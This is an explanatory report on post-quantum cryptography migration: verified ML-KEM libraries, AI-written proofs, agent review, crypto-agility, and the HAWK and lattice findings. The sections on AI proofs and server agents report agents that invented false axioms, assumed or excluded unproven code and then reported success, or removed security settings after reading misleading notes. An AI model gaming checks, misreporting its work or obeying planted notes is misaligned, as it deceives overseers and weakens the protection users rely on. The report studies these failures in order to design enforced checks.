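In May, Amazon Web Services (2026) counted 191 CBMC proofs and 36 HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM. CBMC converts a C function into a logical formula, and a solver searches for an input that would break a rule. In HOL Light, a core of about 400 lines of code checks every step of a proof. Nobody has found an error in that core since 2003. CBMC has no such core, so a bug in CBMC or its solver could make a false claim look proved.

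One of the HOL Light proofs covers the number-theoretic transform, which ML-KEM uses to multiply polynomials quickly. It shows that if every input lies between −8,191 and 8,191, every output lies between −23,594 and 23,594 and equals the correct answer modulo 3,329. The routine stores these values as 16-bit numbers, which can go up to 32,767, so the outputs fit. CBMC then assumes the same limits when it checks the C code that calls the routine. But the developers copy the limits from one tool to the other by hand, so a typing error could invalidate the combined argument.

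The proofs also apply only to specific bytes of assembled code. A different assembler can produce different bytes, and the developers do not yet supply a tool for an insurer to check its own build. The CBMC proofs do not cover 16-bit or 32-bit systems. The evidence that the whole C program computes ML-KEM correctly comes from NIST's known-answer tests, Wycheproof and other tests.

Apple proved that its C code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA matches the standards, and that its faster assembly routines match the C code. This took more than 50,000 proof steps. The work exposed a missing step in an early ML-DSA version that could occasionally have produced wrong results without failing any existing test. The proofs still assume the compiler is correct, and they don't cover every message length for ML-DSA because of a limitation in one of Apple's tools.

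*KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) extends the security proof to the compiled program for an ML-KEM implementation written in Jasmin, a language designed for cryptography. It proves that compiling the code does not improve an attacker's chance of breaking it. The result still depends on the assumption that the underlying lattice problem is hard.

Such proofs have taken a lot of work. *ShannonProver* (2026) puts the effort for ML-KEM at more than ten experts for one or two years. The insurer can avoid most of that work by having its agents call a library with published proofs, but it would still have to test its own payment format and database.

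### When "verified" covers less than it seems

A formally verified library may contain code that its proofs don't cover, and users can easily miss this. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen flaws in Cryspen's libcrux and hpke-rs libraries, which use formal verification. Nine were in code without proofs, including repeated nonces in hpke-rs and a fault that stopped some messages in the Signal app from decrypting.

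The other four mistakes were in the specifications and proofs. For ML-KEM, one specification contained a wrong constant and another left out a step. Such a mistake does not necessarily make the running program wrong, but it removes the assurance the proof was supposed to provide.

Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, replied in February 2026 that proofs remove whole classes of bugs from the code they cover and let reviewers concentrate on the rest. He wrote that each Cryspen project documents which modules have proofs, that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and that the company had begun to make its documentation clearer. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). Kobeissi later added the four flaws above to his paper. His *Verification Facade* (2026) also criticises hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's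 Rust code into a form that a prover can check.

The two sides agree that verified libraries need testing and review, but differ over how clearly Cryspen had explained the limits. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but reports large differences in how the two projects document their scope and rerun their proofs. Before choosing a library, the insurer should ask which files the proofs cover on its processors and whether the developers recheck the proofs after every change.

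### Proofs written by AI

Agents have made proofs much faster to write. A proof is also unusually safe to delegate, because a small program can check every step regardless of who wrote it. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes agents writing proofs for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. Proving one part of ML-KEM initially took the team about six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify an additional algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review.

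The researchers do not calculate a speed-up from these figures because their tools changed along the way and the two tasks differ. Their proofs and supporting libraries come to 237,000 lines for 16,700 lines of Rust. People do not need to read all of that, but they do need to check the specifications, which follow the structure of NIST's standards almost line by line so that a reviewer can compare the two. The proofs do not cover timing.

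Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, had an agent prove the correctness of an existing Rust library for the elliptic curve behind X25519. The proof took 11.4 hours and cost $467. The library's developers had reported that their own proof took three people five months. However, the researchers gave the agent the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts, so it started with more than the developers did.

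An earlier run shows why the checks around an agent matter. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the required statements. The researchers then audited the whole library by hand and found that eleven of the proofs relied on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the agent had made up. Ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs broke other proofs in the library.

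The agent's instructions had forbidden both. Only the rule against changing the specification being proved had an automatic check, and the agent followed that rule for all 451 rounds. The researchers concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is a check that the surrounding software enforces. Their final system has eight gates, including ones that reject new axioms, weakened specifications and damage to other modules. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all eleven statements for $45.

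Philipp found similar behaviour. When an agent could not prove parts of its ML-KEM code, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume those parts were correct, then reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp banned those commands, but the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. He could not simply ban exclusions, because some code, such as networking code, has to stay outside the proof.

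Philipp estimates, based on a single comparison, that agents reduce supervision effort by a factor of 20 to 40 compared with verification by hand. Three modules, including ML-KEM, needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For every post-quantum algorithm in his collection, the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors but do not show that the code computes the right function, so he checked that against known answers.

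A proof can also pass while covering very little. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), an agent delivered proofs for a C hashing library, and all six proof files passed when the researchers rebuilt them. Of the 11 functions with proofs, four only returned an error code, five wrapped a single call to other code, and two passed the work to another function.

Specifications also need human review. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) reports an AI-written description of a protocol that computed the shared key from both parties' secret strings, although neither party had both. The prover could not detect this error because the statement was mathematically valid, even though nobody could run the protocol it described.

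### Agents that test and review each other

Park and colleagues, whose agents moved an ML-KEM and ML-DSA design to a card that stores keys, tried to make such mistakes harder to hide. They divided the work into small units, each of which went through the relevant parts of a seven-stage process:

1. Create a software model that gives the correct output, and check it against NIST's known answers.
2. Have agents write the circuits and supporting software, and compare each piece with the model.
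3. Adjust the circuits until they run at the required speed.
4. Turn every claim about the code into an automatic check, and show that the check can fail.
5. Have separate agents review the unit, each from one viewpoint, such as security. Other agents try to disprove their findings, and another repairs the confirmed problems.
6. Test in simulation, then against published answers, then on the card, and finally in a long run.
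7. Record the result, the time spent and the number of attempts, using categories fixed early in the project.

The fourth stage guards against tests that pass because they never check the relevant behaviour. Each check has to pass on the real code, fail on an input chosen to trigger it, and fail on every copy of the code that contains a small deliberate fault. The project accepted 126 of 129 units, and 106 units had no recorded human edit. Many units needed several attempts, so the acceptance figure is not a first-attempt success rate.

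The agents eventually found four flaws in the older design, which had already been through human review. Two could let a hostile computer connected to the card recover a stored key, even though every output was correct. The other two made the card accept some malformed signatures. To measure how reliably agents find such flaws, the researchers ran new review sessions in which the agents could not see the earlier findings.

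| Code under review | Flaws | Sessions that found them |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with the agent told which part to read | The four known flaws | 54 of 54 found every known flaw in their part |
| Whole older design, with a plain request | Two in key handling | 6 of 6 for each flaw |
| Whole older design, with a plain request | Two in signature checking | 3 of 6 for one, 1 of 6 for the other |
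| New design, with the agent told which part to read | Four planted in signature checking | 20 of 20 |
| New design, with the agent told which part to read | Four planted in key handling | 3 of 20 |

The 54 and the 20 are numbers of review sessions, not flaws. Each planted flaw was a random one-line change, and five sessions looked for each one. Reviewers missed two of the four key-handling flaws in all five sessions. So reviewers did well when they knew where to look, except when the mistake was a small change in the logic that protects keys. In 24 sessions on parts with no planted flaw, reviewers raised three false alarms.

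Formal checks caught all four planted flaws in key handling, but this was guaranteed because the researchers kept a flaw in that part only if a formal check detected it. For two of the four, they had added the check specially for the experiment. The result shows that reviewers miss flaws that a formal check can catch, but it doesn't show how many flaws the formal checks would miss.

A separate formal check on the real designs is better evidence. It tested whether two parts of the card could use the hash circuit at the same time, which had caused one of the original flaws. On the older design, the tool found a case where they could. On the new design, it proved that they could not. When the researchers removed one of the conditions that keep the two parts apart, the proof failed, as it should.

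One operator ran the project with one family of models. Agents using the same model as the reviewers had found the four known flaws, so the first set of sessions could not reveal flaws that this model always misses. In another case, three rounds of agent review approved start-up software that would have wrongly reconfigured part of the processor. Agents reviewing later work found the error two weeks afterwards, before anyone had run the software.

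### Checking the whole system before and after the switch

Most of the insurer's changes will be in ordinary code around the cryptography, such as database columns and file formats. Zhang proposes a three-part research programme for this problem, Automated Quantum-safe Adaptation (AQuA). Detection tools would add the data flows that current inventories leave out. Reusable patterns would guide each change, so that replacing RSA with ML-DSA also widened the relevant fields, tables and messages. Automatic checks would compare the classical and post-quantum versions of a system whenever its code changed, and look for timing leaks.

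The insurer could make such a comparison by running a day's payments through both versions. The signatures would differ, but the amounts, recipients and rejected messages should match. The program should also read back each stored signature and verify it, which would expose any database column that cuts signatures short. AQuA is a short proposal without a working tool or experiments, so it is unknown how much of this it could automate or at what cost.

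Even a correct migration can stop protecting data later without anyone noticing. If somebody removes post-quantum key exchange from a server's settings, the server still starts and most clients connect with the old method. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) distinguishes the protection listed in a server's settings from the protection a connection receives. For example, when two websites share one nginx server, visitors to the second site get whatever key exchange methods the default site allows, even if the second site's settings list a post-quantum method.

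Han built seven configurations that deprived an ordinary client of post-quantum protection and ran four auditing tools on them. No tool's overall grade or pass-or-fail result changed. One tool still gave an A+, although a detailed line of its report correctly showed that the server offered no post-quantum method. The same tool lowered the grade to B for a weak RSA key. An organisation whose software reads only the grade would miss the loss of post-quantum protection. A tool that writes cryptographic inventories also gave the same readiness score, 49.4, whether post-quantum key exchange was on or off.

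Test connections found more faults than checking the settings. Han tested 16 configurations, six of which had lost protection for some client. Searching the edited settings file found two of the six, and checking the server's own list of active settings found four. Test connections from an ordinary client found all six, while those from a client that offered only post-quantum methods found five.

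The choice of test client matters even more for SSH. Some older OpenSSH versions support a post-quantum method based on NTRU Prime but not ML-KEM, while the client in Go's SSH library supports ML-KEM but not NTRU Prime. If a server drops one method, the clients that depend on it lose post-quantum protection. A recent OpenSSH client supports both and would switch to the other, so a tester using it would not notice the loss. None of the 13 released SSH clients that Han examined could detect both losses by itself.

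The insurer should therefore keep a test client for each kind of software its partners use and repeat the connections after every change to a server. Han's tool takes about five seconds for a typical comparison. He chose the configurations by hand, so his results do not show how often such losses happen in practice.

Agents that maintain servers could undo a migration. In one test, an agent using GPT-5.1 read a note claiming that a post-quantum method caused connection failures for older clients. It removed the method in all 40 trials, compared with none of 40 when the note was neutral. In separate trials with realistic work requests and no misleading note, it removed the method in 5 of 180. Claude Sonnet 5 never removed the method in 30 trials, but when similar advice called a check on software signatures unreliable, it made the check ineffective in all 20 trials. Stronger models have come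 out since, and a connection test after each change would catch the removal of a post-quantum method, whichever model was used.

### Who may approve the result

Philipp would use the prover to check whether code is correct and have people decide what must be proved. Ugochukwu would still have a person examine the code. In practice, some companies are moving towards AI review. The company that He and colleagues studied did so when its developers' output grew.

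The best argument for having agents review other agents' work is that they can find flaws people miss. Human reviewers had missed all four flaws in the older card design, and a typical agent session found the known flaws in the part it reviewed in about six minutes. An organisation can also afford to have every change reviewed by agents, but not by cryptographers.

A reviewer based on the same model as the author may share its blind spots, which is the main argument against this kind of review. Running more sessions may not solve this. If each session had an independent 15% chance of finding a flaw, as the result of 3 out of 20 suggests, five sessions would have a 56% chance of finding it and 19 would have a 95% chance. But if no session of that model can find the flaw, more sessions would not help. Park and colleagues plan to try reviewers based on other models but have not published results.

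Human review is slow and missed the card's flaws, but it caught the agents' invented axioms, the assumed ML-KEM proofs and the impossible protocol. In each case, the agent had changed or misunderstood what it was supposed to establish, and the prover could not detect this. Experts' time is therefore best spent on the specification and on any exception to the checks, such as a new axiom or a piece of code left out of a proof. Software can enforce the rest without relying on the agent to report whether it complied.

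For the insurer, this suggests that agents and automatic checks could approve routine edits, such as widening a column and adding a test that reads back a full-length signature. A specialist should approve changes to code that handles keys, even if reviewing agents found nothing, because the agents did worst on that code. A person should also approve each step that is hard to undo, including creating the real signing key, connecting it to the payment system and switching off the old algorithm. In Park and colleagues' project, the operator carried out every action on the physical card.

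The contract for each connection needs approval before the agent starts, because every later check depends on it. The insurer's staff can approve the part about their own system, but only the bank can confirm which keys, contexts and errors its software expects.

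## Replacing algorithms once, or making them easy to replace again

The insurer may have to migrate more than once. If researchers find a serious weakness in ML-DSA in 2033, the insurer will need another signature algorithm, another round of tests with the bank and another weekend for the switch. Agents make two strategies practical. They can replace ECDSA with ML-DSA wherever it occurs, which is the quickest way to meet the deadlines, and leave any later replacement to later agents. Or they can restructure the programs while replacing ECDSA, so that the next replacement only requires changing a setting.

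Most organisations can still choose between these approaches because the first replacement has barely begun. *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA* (Ferry, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the private keys GitGuardian observed in November 2026 were post-quantum, while about 55% were RSA keys and 45% were elliptic-curve keys. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys and passwords, and its sample may not be typical.

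### What crypto-agility means

NIST describes cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding systems, differently for systems, protocols and organisations. A system is agile if its owner can add new algorithms and stop using vulnerable ones without disrupting it. A protocol is agile if the two ends can still communicate while a new algorithm is introduced, and can rule out the old one. An organisation is agile if it can add and retire algorithms quickly without large changes to its infrastructure. By this standard, an insurer that can add ML-DSA in a day but cannot switch off ECDSA is not agile.

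Past algorithm replacements were slow. NIST approved AES in 2001 to replace the Triple DES cipher, but did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST now wants everyone to stop using it by the end of 2030. NIST expects more transitions after the post-quantum one.

### How a system becomes agile

The first step is a common interface. The insurer's payment program calls a separate component to sign a payment, and that component selects the algorithm. Adding a new algorithm then requires a new component but no change to the payment program. The TNO team similarly restructured its code so that the business functions no longer referred to particular algorithms.

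The component follows a central policy, which a security team can change for every program at once. NIST gives the example of a policy that forbids new encryption with Triple DES but still allows decryption, so that people can read their old files. The insurer could likewise forbid new ECDSA signatures but still check archived ones.

Stored data also needs an algorithm label. If the insurer's database holds only signatures, every program that reads them must treat them as ECDSA. If each record instead holds an algorithm identifier, a length and then the signature, old and new signatures can share one table.

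Some protocols give each algorithm its own identifier, and others give one to each permitted combination, called a cipher suite. With four key-establishment methods, four signature schemes and three ciphers, the first approach needs 11 identifiers and the second up to 48. Cipher suites make it harder to leave a choice unspecified, but their number grows quickly as algorithms are added. With separate identifiers, each program has to work out which combinations are safe.

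Finally, the two ends need a way to agree on an algorithm. When they negotiate, the hospital's system lists the algorithms it supports, and the insurer's server picks one that its own policy allows. Standards bodies usually require every implementation to support at least one common set, so that any two can connect. Secure email has no live negotiation, but email programs can share lists of the algorithms they accept. A sender can move to a new algorithm once it appears on every recipient's list.

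With all this in place, the insurer could replace ML-DSA by installing a new component, creating a key, waiting for the bank to accept the new identifier and then changing the policy. It would still need the bank's cooperation and a test.

An interface cannot hide every difference between algorithms. Some old protocols have no place for the extra message that ML-KEM needs, and a program written for RSA would not normally supply the context string that ML-DSA takes. NIST lists a common interface for cryptography as unfinished work, because it has to be general enough to keep working when the algorithm changes and specific enough to be useful.

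### Proxies for code that nobody can change

Some of the insurer's programs are too old or too poorly understood to restructure. For these, NIST suggests a crypto gateway, a separate machine or program that intercepts the traffic and wraps it in a post-quantum connection. The old program sends its data as before, and the insurer can update the gateway without changing the program.

A sidecar does the same job for modern systems made of many small services. It is a proxy that runs beside each service and handles its connections. A central system sets the rules for all the sidecars.

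Jingar (2026), in *Policy-Governed Post-Quantum Migration for Legacy Microservices Using Ephemeral Sidecar Architectures*, proposes adding temporary sidecars to legacy services. The system maps which services talk to each other and checks which connections the policy allows it to change. Each sidecar then chooses between classical, hybrid and purely post-quantum cryptography by finding the option with the highest value of

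S − λO

S is the security strength of the option, O is its performance overhead, and λ is the weight the organisation gives to speed. If the connection slows down too much or a "trust score" falls too low, the system removes the sidecar and returns to classical cryptography.

Jingar compared the design with two published migration frameworks in a simulation of 50 legacy services.

| Measure | Cryptographic Migration Framework | Institutional-sectoral framework | Sidecars |
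|---|---|---|---|
| Average downtime during migration | 45 minutes | 32 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Added delay in communication | 18 ms | 15 ms | 11 ms |
| Time to recover after a rollback | 120 seconds | 95 seconds | 18 seconds |

These results are weak evidence. Jingar does not describe the simulator, the traffic or the post-quantum algorithms. The two frameworks are mainly methods for taking inventories and coordinating institutions, so the downtime reported for them depends on how Jingar implemented them as software. Removing a proxy plausibly takes less time than reinstalling a program, but the exact figures may not carry over to a real system.

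The rollback rule is also risky because an attacker who can delay the insurer's traffic might push a connection past its limit and make the system switch to weaker cryptography. It would be safer to fall back to another post-quantum option, or to keep the slow connection and alert somebody.

Proxies also protect only part of the insurer's system. A gateway can protect claims coming from the hospitals, but the link between the gateway and the old program keeps its old protection. The gateway doesn't protect signatures already in the database. It could add an ML-DSA signature to each outgoing payment file, but the bank would still have to verify that signature.

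### The costs of having a choice

Every extra option adds code to test. Three key establishment methods, three signature schemes and two ciphers make 18 combinations, and the insurer would have to try each one with each partner. In practice, it would probably test only the one it uses. NIST warns that optional features can leave code that rarely runs, where bugs go unnoticed. Cloudflare and Google encountered this problem when larger keys broke firewalls that, according to the standard, should have handled them.

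The insurer therefore can't rely on a switch that nobody has used. It could reduce this risk by sending a small share of its real traffic through the backup algorithm, or by switching over fully once a year. In NIST's outline of how organisations become more agile, the third of four levels includes continuous testing of this kind.

Attackers can also interfere with negotiation. Suppose a hospital's system offers both the hybrid and X25519 alone, and an attacker deletes the hybrid from the list on its way to the insurer. The insurer's server would choose X25519, and the attacker could record the session to decrypt later. TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption protocol, prevents this by having the server sign a hash of the opening exchange. The hospital's system would find that the hash doesn't match what it sent and end the connection. NIST notes that the protection on a negotiation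 should be at least as strong as the algorithms being negotiated. A server that still signs with ECDSA falls short of this if an attacker can forge ECDSA signatures during the connection.

Algorithm identifiers can cause similar trouble. JSON Web Tokens, a common format for logins, carry a label that names their signature algorithm, and the label could be "none", meaning no signature. In 2015, researchers found that several libraries relied on this label, so anyone could write a token, label it "none" and have it accepted. The insurer's programs should therefore check each label against their own policy.

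A central policy makes algorithms easier to change, but one mistaken edit to it could weaken every program at once. In Han's experiments, an agent removed a post-quantum method from a server's settings every time it read a misleading note.

### One good option in each version

Some engineers would rather avoid these drawbacks by giving a protocol one good set of algorithms and no negotiation. If one of the algorithms fails, they publish a new version of the protocol and everybody upgrades. WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private networks, works this way. A WireGuard connection cannot fall back to a weak cipher because the protocol doesn't contain one.

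NIST agrees that fewer options mean less testing and fewer ways to attack a system, and that a protocol with one method of key establishment is easier to analyse. It recommends avoiding unnecessary options and removing algorithms once they are disallowed. But NIST also notes that a new protocol version usually takes a standards body a lot of work, so it is easier to change algorithms by using identifiers.

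The post-quantum migration has tested both approaches. TLS 1.3 dropped many old algorithms but kept identifiers for the rest, so browsers could add the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 without a new version of TLS. WireGuard relies on X25519 and has no identifier for selecting a different algorithm. Its users can mix an extra secret key into each connection, but they need a separate post-quantum method to agree on that key.

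Changing algorithms by releasing a new protocol version still requires some negotiation, because until every computer has the new version, the two ends of a connection have to decide which one to use. The POODLE attack, published in 2014, exploited this. Browsers that failed to connect would try again with an older version of the protocol, so an attacker could force them to use it by making connections fail.

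One option per version may suit the insurer's internal connections, because the insurer can upgrade both ends in the same weekend. The hospitals will not all upgrade together, so connections to them need a period in which both the old and new algorithms work.

### HAWK and the pace of discovery

The case for agility depends on how likely it is that algorithms will need replacing again, and two discoveries in 2026 suggest that AI has made this more likely. The first concerned HAWK, a candidate for a future NIST signature standard. Its security depends on it being hard to work out how a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, relates to a disguised copy of itself.

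Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but did not know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. Exploiting it cuts the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the small challenge size, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would have to double its key size to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal.

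HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos found a flaw in it. The model took about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew it. Wetmore works for Entrust, which sells tools for managing cryptography, and argues that organisations now need to be able to change algorithms quickly. He also thinks the case shows that public review works, because the flaw came to light before anyone had deployed HAWK.

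Checking such results can take longer than finding them. In the same project, the model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. An organisation may therefore hear of a possible break long before anyone can confirm it.

In August 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed an efficient quantum method that would also solve important lattice problems. fprox's blog post *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* explained that ML-KEM and ML-DSA would be at risk if the method worked, but the post's title now ends with "(update: No!)". An insurer that had dropped ML-KEM at the first alarm would have done a lot of unnecessary work, so the ability to change algorithms quickly is most useful to organisations that also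 know when to wait.

### The attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with help from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. In an unstructured scheme, all the coefficients in the equations behind the public key are random. In ML-KEM, the coefficients form 256-by-256 blocks, and the first column of each block determines the others. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but it gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

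Cryptographers believed that the cost of attacking such lattices grew exponentially with the block size, n. Anthropic's attack grows much more slowly. If k is the number of blocks along one side, the cost is roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. The table shows what this kind of growth means, using made-up formulas that start at the same cost.

| Block size n | Exponential growth, 2^(n/4) | Slower growth, n^(log₂ n) |
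|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^100 |

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which brings together 21 academic and industry cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far less computation, yet even they are well out of reach. The new attack gains its advantage only as n grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security by increasing k.

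CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards. It recommended continuing the migration, because delay would leave people relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now. He thinks they are more likely to expose data by making a mistake while hurrying to change keys or algorithms.

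The cryptographers still took the result seriously. Three independent researchers confirmed the theoretical attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026), and one said it surprised them. CIRG expects improvements soon but cannot yet tell whether they will make real systems easier to break. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. The other papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

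### Criticism of the announcement

Otto describes days of rumours before the papers appeared, including a Guardian report that AI companies were holding findings that could upend the security of the internet. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traces some of the alarm to vague social media posts by employees of the AI companies. Walsh (2026) complains in an angry opinion piece, *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, that security teams had to drop other work to reassure customers and journalists about a result with no practical effect.

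Walsh has a point about the rumours, since a security team cannot assess a hint. His criticism of the papers themselves is less convincing. Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then published the work in full so others could check it. The papers also state that the attacks are impractical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed the research. Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people should trust cryptography because it has survived determined attacks, and that companies should disclose findings responsibly without slowing research down. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells a form of encryption that usually relies on lattices, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence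 in lattice-based cryptography.

The lattice papers are separate from the undisclosed weaknesses behind the December warnings. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies say those weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Ferry also treats the two as unrelated. The lattice attack needs a quantum computer and concerns the new algorithms, while the undisclosed findings probably concern older algorithms and ordinary computers. The December warnings are a reason to replace the old algorithms sooner, and the lattice papers are a reason to prepare for possibly replacing the new ones.

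### What a second replacement might involve

If someone made the lattice attack practical, the insurer would need a different kind of algorithm. NIST has chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for key establishment. FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, is another candidate. For signatures, the insurer could already use SLH-DSA.

| Key establishment method | Public key (bytes) | Reply (bytes) |
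|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| HQC-192 | about 4,500 | about 9,000 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | about 15,600 | about 15,700 |

An interface alone is not enough, because signature sizes differ so much between algorithms. If agents widened the insurer's signature column from 72 bytes to the 2,420 that ML-DSA-44 needs, the system would fail again with SLH-DSA, whose smallest signature takes 7,856. NIST advises designers to avoid assumptions about particular algorithms and to allow for large growth in keys and signatures. An agent that is already editing the column can make it variable in length with almost no extra work. This is probably the easiest kind of agility to add, but the insurer has to ask for it in the agent's instructions.

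The usual hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 would not help much against a practical version of the lattice attack, because a quantum computer powerful enough to break ML-KEM-768 in this way could also break X25519. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids whose components are based on different mathematics, and NIST notes that some standards bodies are considering hybrids of two post-quantum algorithms. CIRG also advises choosing the highest security level that each application can support.

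Agility does not help a device whose key and signature-checking code are fixed at the factory. NIST advises using the most conservative algorithm for such devices from the start. For a satellite that will run for twenty years, that could mean accepting SLH-DSA's long signatures.

### Whether cheap rewriting makes agility unnecessary

If agents can rewrite a program in an afternoon, the insurer might not need to build in flexibility. It could replace ECDSA with ML-DSA now and ask an agent to replace ML-DSA if that fails. The code would stay simpler, with no unused options for attackers to exploit.

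However, agents also make the restructuring faster. As an invented example, suppose an insurer's system has 300 places that need changing, about as many as the files that TNO changed. In each place, a person takes one hour to replace the algorithm, plus 15 minutes for review, or four hours to restructure the code, plus 30 minutes for review. Replacing the algorithm again later takes as long as the first time, or 20 hours of testing if the insurer has restructured the system.

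| Who does the work | Hours to replace | Hours to restructure | Restructuring pays off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write and review | 375 | 1,350 | the third later change |
| Agents write ten times faster, and people review | 105 | 270 | the second |
| The same, but restructured code takes twice as long to review | 105 | 420 | the fourth |
| Agents write, and automatic checks cut review time by 80% | 45 | 150 | the fifth |

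If agents speed up only the writing of code, restructuring becomes slightly more attractive. Faster review reverses this, because each later replacement then takes less work and agility saves less. The choice therefore depends mainly on how much work it takes to check each rewrite, which agents have reduced much less than the work of writing it. If the insurer expects only one more replacement in the next twenty years, restructuring would take more work than it saves in all of these cases.

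Labour is also only part of the cost. In an emergency, the insurer would have to review, test and install hundreds of rewritten files while other companies did the same, so specialists would be scarce. With an agile system, it would do most of that checking in advance. But if nobody has tried the backup algorithm, the insurer would discover any faults in its design during the emergency.

Agents can rewrite only what the insurer controls, so they cannot relabel signatures in the bank's archive or change the format that 50 hospitals have agreed to use. Making algorithms easy to replace again is therefore most valuable in stored records, file formats and connections with outside partners. In a program that the insurer owns and can replace in one step, replacing the algorithm once may be enough.

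Whichever approach it chooses, the insurer should keep the written contract for each connection, the tests against independent software and the sample payments from the first migration. A later agent could reuse most of them with a different algorithm, and a reviewer would not have to work out again what the bank expects.
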